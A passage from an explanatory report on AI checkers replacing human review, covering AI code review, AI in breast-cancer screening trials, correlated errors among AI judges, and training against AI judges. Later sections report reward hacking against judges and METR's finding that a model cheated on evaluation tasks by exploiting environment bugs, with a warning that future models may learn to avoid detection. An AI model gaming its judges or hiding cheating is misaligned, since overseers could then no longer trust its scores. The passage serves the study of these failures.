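ChatGPT-4 Turbo was also several generations old when the study appeared in April 2026, and it handled long inputs poorly. When Crupi and colleagues gave it all the files that a change affected and the files those imported, it matched only 4% of the human comments and approved 56% of the pull requests without raising any problem. Current agents can search a project themselves, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they review code.

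Whether a developer adopts a suggestion is a somewhat better standard, because someone who knows the project has judged it. But developers can reject good advice and accept bad advice. Defects found after a merge are even better evidence, since they don't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

### Bugs that people had already missed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company now has its Claude models review proposed changes to the company's code before anyone can merge them. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its website claude.ai and estimated that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users.

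All of these bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so the estimate doesn't show how many of the bugs caught by people would also be caught by the AI. Suppose human reviewers catch 60 out of 100 bugs and the other 40 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches a third of those 40 will find about 13. It might also catch all of the 60 that people catch, or none of them, so it could catch anywhere from 13 to 73 of the 100 bugs. A company that uses both human and AI reviewers will catch 73 in either case, but one that replaces its human reviewers with the AI might catch only 13, down from 60.

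Anthropic's figure is therefore a good argument for adding an AI reviewer, but not for removing the human ones. The benefit of adding one also depends on people still reviewing as carefully as before. Crupi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 29 professional developers, in which those who started with an AI review focused on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere.

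Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, label patches that fix earlier mistakes, so the same kind of test can be run on public code. In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, Paf (2026) reports that Google's AI reviewer Sashiko caught about half of the bugs in a set of patches that later needed such fixes. The report is second-hand and, again, covers only bugs that human reviewers had missed. Another reader objected that a convincing but mistaken comment could lead a developer to break working code, so the catch rate alone can't show that the code gets better. Paf replied that Sashiko seldom makes confident claims that are wrong.

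Anthropic makes a similar claim for the code reviewer it sells. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) says that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Several agents look for bugs and then try to confirm them before reporting them, so the reviewer's precision may well be high. But the figure leaves out any incorrect findings that engineers ignore without marking, so the true error rate could be higher. Since Anthropic introduced the reviewer, the share of its pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

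Reviews by Anthropic's product cost $15 to $25 each, more than 100 times as much as the most expensive ones in Shen and colleagues' experiment, so that experiment may understate what a more thorough AI reviewer can do. Running the product on the same 90 patches would cost about $1,350 to $2,250. Anthropic didn't present it as a full replacement for people, and left the decision to approve a change to a human reviewer.

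AI reviewers have been most clearly successful at finding security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic says that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. An engineer can often confirm such a finding by building the attack and seeing whether it works. According to Anthropic, teams now struggle to fix vulnerabilities as quickly as the model finds them.

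Such findings don't show how many vulnerabilities the model missed. That number is very important if a team wants to merge a change because an AI found nothing wrong with it, though it matters little to an engineer fixing a confirmed flaw.

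## What happened when AI took over a reading in cancer screening?

Breast screening is one of the few fields where researchers have let AI replace part of an expert check and then counted the errors that got through. In a Swedish trial, AI replaced the second radiologist for most women, and researchers followed the women for two years to see who developed cancer.

### Double reading

Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the second reading doubles the work even though the vast majority of scans are negative.

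The second reader catches some of the cancers that the first one misses. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 women. Even with two radiologists, the German programme detected only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

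### Cancers that appear between screenings

When radiologists call a woman back, further tests show whether she has cancer. Women whose mammograms look normal don't get those tests, so the number of cancers found at screening can't show how many were missed. Some missed cancers are found later, when a woman develops symptoms. A cancer diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one is called an interval cancer. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening. They are also good evidence of missed cases, because the diagnosis doesn't depend on how the radiologist or the AI read the mammogram.

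Some interval cancers grow quickly after the screening and others are invisible in dense tissue, so not every one is a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 31%. This matters less in a large randomised trial, because fast-growing and hidden cancers should be about equally common in both groups.

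### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers running the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with an AI system, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were instructed to call the woman back unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm. So a radiologist still read every scan with the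 AI's help, and the AI replaced the second reader for more than nine in ten women.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* in January 2026. The table combines them with the earlier results.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
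| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) while doing 44% fewer readings. They called back only seven more women who had no cancer.

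The result for interval cancers is less certain. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI wasn't much worse than double reading and set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, which the result only just meets. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", which the trial did not establish. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

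### What were the extra cancers?

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the medical term for a checker's recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. They calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total found at screening or in the interval, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Any extra cancer found at screening raises this figure, even if it would never have caused symptoms.

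Because women were randomly assigned, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years if screening had missed them. Many would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may spare a patient harsher treatment. Others might never have harmed the patient. Screening researchers call finding such cancers overdiagnosis, and treating them does harm.

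The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue. The number of in situ cancers of the least aggressive kind didn't increase. Results from later screenings would better show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

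MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show how well AI would do alone. The radiologists called back only 39% of the women whose scans Transpara had placed in the riskiest 1%. If every woman with a score of 10 had come back for tests, there would have been 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. AJMC quotes Gommers saying the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

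### The PRAIM study

German researchers studied more women but didn't assign them at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on 461,818 women who attended screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use software with an AI system called Vara MG for each scan. The system tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the system had rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

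After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, and radiologists using AI called back slightly fewer women. Before adjustment, the difference in detection was much smaller, at 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and radiologists using AI called back 16% more women.

The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI software for scans the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest. They did this partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, more of the cancers ended up in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues called this "severe selection bias" and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag.

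Such an adjustment can correct only for the influences on radiologists' choices that the researchers recorded. Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias by running the analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval runs from about −10% to +12%. Random assignment also protects against unrecorded differences, so MASAI is better evidence that AI caused the improvement, even though PRAIM had four times as many women. Some PRAIM researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

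The warnings are more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 warnings, and 204 of those cases turned out to be cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

### Can normal scans go unread?

Radiologists would save far more time if they didn't read the scans that AI tags as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read them. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and they would have called back 15% fewer women and found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. Radiologists had found only 20 cancers among the almost 155,000 scans tagged as normal in the AI group.

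But that calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, and the study had no data on interval cancers yet. Radiologists may also have missed some cancers because of the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. In the control group, where radiologists couldn't see the tags, they found 25 cancers among about 107,000 scans that the AI had classified as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups weren't random, so this is only weak evidence that the tag led radiologists to miss cancers.

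In Spain, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a trial of 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI strategy counted every scan that AI classified as low risk as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The same women's scans also had standard double reading for comparison, so radiologists still read the low-risk ones. The AI strategy would have cut radiologists' reading workload by 64%. It found 15% more cancers (7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3), but it called back 15% more women for further tests, and its recall rate failed the trial's test for being no worse than double reading.

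Yao and Chae describe a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian scans, in which a similar strategy would have removed about 70% of the reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A programme would have to decide whether the time saved, which radiologists could spend on the more difficult scans, is worth missing those cancers.

Regulators have already allowed some systems outside breast screening to issue normal results on their own. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs of adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. Patients with a negative result are supposed to return in a year, while cases that need an expert are passed on. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays that it classifies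 as free of abnormalities and leaves the rest to radiologists. Before ChestLink works alone at a hospital, Oxipit audits past images there, and then people check the system's reports for a time.

### Results from other programmes

Replacing one radiologist with AI is a smaller step than leaving scans unread. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women. A British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing AI in place of the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

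The reported gains are larger in Denmark, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. However, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises caution about such before-and-after comparisons, since other things can change at the same time. It concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader, but that nobody has produced the evidence needed to let it replace radiologists.

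A system that works in one programme may also need adjusting in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system (version 1.2) on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. With 39 months of follow-up, the AI found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first reader. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. But when the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging a scan because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

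AI can also pick out women who might benefit from a different test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast*, reports on a trial among women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't.

### Why other fields can't easily repeat this test

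A radiologist reading a screening mammogram decides only whether to call the woman back. Referees of a scientific paper have to answer many questions, and they often disagree.

Screening programmes also examine enough people to measure rare errors. Even so, MASAI's 106,000 women had only 175 interval cancers, barely enough to rule out a 20% increase. A large conference or software company might handle enough work for a similar trial, but a journal that receives a few hundred papers a year doesn't.

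Most importantly, Sweden's cancer registry records diagnoses whether or not a radiologist called the woman back. Science has no such registry of errors, so a mistake in a published paper may be found only if someone looks for it, and people probably look hardest at famous papers. Software comes closer to having one, because some bugs cause visible failures that developers can trace to the change that introduced them. Other bugs, including many security flaws, can go unnoticed for years.

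MASAI's final results came out almost five years after the trial began, and by then the tested version of Transpara was old. Using an old version matters less for mammograms than for papers or code, because tumours don't change in response to the software used to detect them.

The trial was also relatively safe because a radiologist still read every scan. A journal could get similar protection by replacing one referee with AI and keeping the others, but a software team that bans human review has no reviewer to catch what the AI misses.

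## How do AI checkers fail?

Authors can revise a paper or program until an AI reviewer accepts it, even if it still contains errors. Even when nobody does this, adding a second AI reviewer may help little, because it may miss the same errors as the first. Neither problem shows up in a checker's average accuracy.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors, and a team accepts work if neither of them objects. If the misses are independent, both checkers miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the errors. If they tend to miss the same ones, more get through. With $m$ for the share of errors that each checker misses and $\rho$ for the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

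$$m^2 + \rho m(1-m)$$

The first term is the share of errors both checkers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra share they both miss because their misses are correlated. (If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's variance is $m(1-m)$, and multiplying that by the correlation gives the covariance.) With a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 19.5% of errors, more than twice as many as in the independent case. The second checker still catches 70% of all errors, but only 35% of those the first one missed. Testing each checker separately would show 70% recall whatever the correlation.

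### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had each picked a wrong answer at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

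Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking an exam also agree on them more often than random choice would predict. But a checker is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, often most of all those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions they got right and it got wrong.

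*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. (For two equally accurate models, this is the $\rho$ in the formula above.) The paper's measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gives to each answer.

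Goel and colleagues had nine open models judge answers by 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

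Newer models also tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a September 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five small open models were right only 63% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was lower, at 0.18.

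Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this correlation. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of pairs, and each judge independently makes a real mistake on another 4%. The judges would score about 92%, and their errors would appear correlated at 0.46, because judges who answered correctly would be marked wrong together wherever the key was wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the key and found little effect, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, whose real mistakes far outnumber any errors in the key. The true correlation between the three strongest judges could be well below 0.56.

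A common way to summarise a panel of $n$ judges is to estimate how many independent votes it is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

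Human annotators did better on this measure, at 5.8 votes. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. The comparison therefore can't show that people have fewer shared blind spots.

### Do models favour their own work?

An AI reviewer may be especially lenient towards work by the same model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that three models could tell their own texts from those by humans and other models more often than chance. The better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own texts.

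Favouring one's own work isn't always a bias, though. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that early studies didn't separate this from bias. *Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at wrong answers to questions about medical images. Models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', although they weren't told who had written which. This could happen without a model recognising its own work, if it misses the same errors when checking that it made when answering, so removing the author's name may not help.

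Self-preference varies a lot between models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a medical benchmark, while Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The bias was smaller for criteria easier to verify. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that judge descriptions of images, found a fairly strong preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a weak one in GPT-4o.

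A model can still catch many of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 programs they had written, all with provable security flaws. The models flagged 70 as vulnerable. But because every program was flawed, a model that called all code vulnerable would have got a perfect score.

### What makes a second checker independent?

Using a checker from another company may not help much with the strongest models. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Lu and colleagues found that, even across model families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

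A different checker is useful only if it is also accurate enough. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, where the leading models did much worse, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

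It is hard to measure how much a checker's independence helps by itself, because replacing one model with another changes both the checker's blind spots and its ability. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reviewed work by a single model, and the paper acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of different blind spots from the effect of different ability.

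Giving the second checker different evidence may help more. Two reviewers who read only the manuscript will both miss convincingly invented data, even if they are completely different models. A reviewer with access to the laboratory's raw files might notice. Similarly, the system that retrieved cited papers found far more of the planted citation errors in astrophysics than models that didn't.

A different method can also expose different errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used AI systems to look for mistakes in the formal specifications of programs. When GPT-5.4 tried to write programs and prove that they met the specifications, it exposed 41 of the 81 flawed specifications. For 33 of the others, it wrote a program and a valid proof that the program met the flawed specification. Comparing specifications exposed 72 of the 81 but also raised eight false alarms.

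*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) combined four AI code checkers that looked for different kinds of problem. The correlations between the checkers were only 0.05 to 0.25, and together they found 76% of the bugs in a set of 99 code samples. But each extra checker added less than the one before (14.9, 13.5 and then 11.2 percentage points).

### What pooling does to false alarms

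Adding a checker whose errors correlate with the others' can still raise recall, because it only has to catch some errors that they missed. It also adds some false alarms. The table assumes that two checkers each miss 30% of errors and reject 5% of good work.

| When the team rejects work | Errors caught | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker objects, with no second checker | 70% | 5% |
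| Either checker objects, correlation 0 | 91% | 9.8% |
| Either checker objects, correlation 0.5 | 80.5% | 7.4% |
| Both checkers object, correlation 0.5 | 59.5% | 2.6% |

In a batch of 1,000 items with 10 wrong ones, the second checker in the third row catches about one more error and raises more than 20 extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Pooling caught nearly all the planted errors in the psychology papers but left hundreds of comments per paper to sort through.

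Requiring both checkers to object, as in the last row, reduces false alarms but misses every error that only one noticed. A majority vote among a larger panel has the same drawback. A team that wants to catch rare errors should therefore follow up single objections, perhaps with a different kind of check, instead of letting the other reviewers outvote them.

### Trying until something passes

So far, each piece of work has had only one chance to pass. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong work, and an author revises a wrong proof after each rejection without fixing it. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is

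$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

A test that submitted each item once would still measure a false acceptance rate of 5%. To keep the chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong attempts down to 5%, the checker could accept no more than about 0.26% of wrong attempts.

An author can resubmit a paper without intending to deceive anyone, since journals ask for revisions and these often fix the real problem. The attempts also aren't independent. A checker that has correctly identified the flaw will probably reject every version that contains it, so the true figure could be well below 64%. But if the checker explains its rejections, the author learns what it detects, and the chance of acceptance may rise with each attempt. An AI system can also make thousands of revisions in the time a person takes to make two.

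A journal could limit the number of attempts, or have a second checker examine the final version without ever giving the author feedback. The second option works only if the two checkers miss different errors. Otherwise, work revised to pass the first will tend to pass the second too.

### Training a model against a judge

In reinforcement learning, a second model, called a judge, often scores the answers of the model being trained. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their high scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising because of the biases while true quality stalls or falls.

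Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large judge to stand in for the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the smaller judges, either by training or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In both cases, the true score first rose and then fell. For the method that keeps the best of $n$ answers, the gain in true score followed

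$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly that improvement wears off. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Choosing from more answers increases $d$ slowly, from about 2.4 with 1,000 answers to 3.2 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

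The fall suggests that the judge was wrong in a systematic way that mattered more as the answers changed. Ordinary random noise in its scores wouldn't cause a fall, because although the best-scoring answers would be worse than they looked, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average. True quality improved more with larger judges and with judges trained on more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate judge.

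Newer judges have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge's score rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. At the start of medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. By the end, it rejected 65%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains.

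A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better. The panel rejected only 15% to 21% of its new medical credits, with no upward trend, and the benchmark score kept improving. But a judge can also apply a bad list of criteria correctly. When the panel used the list, it preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions. Without the list, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Over 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things that an answer should include, perhaps because those are easier to list than all the ways an answer can go wrong. (The panel also consists of AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

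An AI judge may be misled even when it has the correct answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gave a small Qwen2.5 model the answers to school mathematics problems and used it as the judge. The judge's scores rose steeply, while the share of problems that the trained model solved peaked early. A program that only compared final answers would have been harder to mislead.

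A model trained with an AI judge can also extend the judge's errors to questions that were not in its training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted only the answers it was most confident in, and it rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the model replied "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked that reply, it still gave the right answer 94% of the time.

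Overall accuracy and the share of unanswered questions didn't reveal the problem, because an equally strict judge without this blind spot produced similar figures. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, since the judges mostly flagged the same answers as doubtful.

### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

A model can sometimes get a better score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

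The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The three calculations differed only in how they treated the cheating METR had detected. Any cheating it missed would have counted as success in all of them.

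This also makes a fall in detected cheating hard to interpret. METR warns that if future models show much less of this kind of behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

### When could people rely on an AI checker?

An organisation considering a handover would first need to know the checker's error rates on the work people actually submit. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on part of a test set, but it agreed only 52% of the time on the full set. Error rates may also depend on who wrote the work, so Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend measuring them separately for each combination of judge and model. If people can resubmit work, the organisation needs to know both how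 much wrong work passes on each attempt and how much eventually gets through.

If the organisation relies on several checkers, it also has to measure how many errors they all miss. Counting the companies that the models come from doesn't measure this. Hossain and colleagues suggest estimating the overlap from a small set of examples with trusted answers. Out of 100 known errors, the two checkers at the start of this section would both miss about 9 if their misses were independent and about 20 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

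The checker must also remain accurate when authors or AI systems are trying to satisfy it. Testing it on ordinary work can't show whether it does. The organisation would have to let someone keep revising work to pass the checker, then judge the results with evidence that wasn't used in the revisions.

Escalating uncertain cases to a person works well only if the checker tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models rate their confidence in their own answers to multiple-choice questions. On a set of science questions, 27% of the answers were wrong among the 80% Qwen-7B was most confident in, and 12% were wrong among the most confident half. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 40% to 35%.

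Finally, the organisation has to repeat these tests whenever someone updates a model, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, so 13.2% of errors get past both. If an update reduces each checker's misses to 20% but raises the correlation to 0.6, the share that gets past both rises to 13.6%.

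## How can people test a checker that is better than they are?

Once a checker makes fewer mistakes than an expert, the expert's verdicts are no longer a reliable standard, because the expert will usually be wrong when the two disagree.

Scoring checkers by how often they agree with an expert can even rank a worse checker above a better one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for simple right-or-wrong questions. Suppose an expert judges 80 of 100 papers correctly. Checker A gets the same 80 right, plus five that the expert got wrong. Checker B gets the same 80 right, plus 15 that the expert got wrong. B is better, with 95 correct verdicts to A's 85. But A agrees with the expert on 95 papers (80 where both are right and 15 where both are wrong) and B agrees on only 85, so the tester would choose A.

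### Rechecking only the disagreements

When the machine and the first expert disagree, people can ask more experts to look again. Rechecking only those cases fixes some of the labels but makes the machine look more accurate than it is.

Suppose a machine and an expert each accept or reject the same 1,000 papers and disagree on 100. Other experts recheck those 100 and find that the machine was right on 60 and the expert on 40. The machine and the first expert agreed on the other 900 papers, but both were wrong on 30 of them.

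| How the tester scores the verdicts | Machine correct | Expert correct |
|---|---|---|
| By the expert's original verdicts | 900 | 1,000 |
| After rechecking the 100 disagreements | 960 | 940 |
| After rechecking all 1,000 papers | 930 | 910 |

Rechecking the disagreements can only raise the machine's score, because nobody rechecks the papers where it agreed with the expert. Here the machine seems to be wrong 4% of the time, but the true figure is 7%. Its 20-paper lead over the expert is still correct, since the mistakes they share count equally for both. So this method can show which of the two is better, but not how often either is wrong, which anyone planning a handover also needs to know.

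The inflation grows with the number of shared mistakes, so it will probably be worst for a machine trained on experts' verdicts. The corrected labels also penalize any third checker whenever it catches an error that both the machine and the expert missed.

Rechecking a random sample of the agreements removes most of the problem. If the experts also recheck 300 of the 900 papers, they should find about ten shared mistakes, so the tester can estimate that there are 30 in all. The experts shouldn't know which verdict came from the machine or which papers were in dispute.

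### An audit of human labels

In April 2026, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues reported a small audit of this sort of label in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They were building an AI checker that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a website. AgentRewardBench, an existing test set for such checkers, contains 1,302 recordings of agents at work, labelled by human experts. Rosset and colleagues took a random sample of 30 recordings labelled "success" and had an expert re-examine them. The expert judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a screenshot from a desktop computer, but it chose a mattress whose picture was a screenshot from a phone.

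An accurate checker would have rejected all eight and lost a point each time. With only 30 recordings, though, the share of wrong "success" labels could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 46%. (Rosset and colleagues call their 27% a false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted items that were wrong. To get the false acceptance rate, they would have needed to know how many failed recordings the original experts had correctly rejected.)

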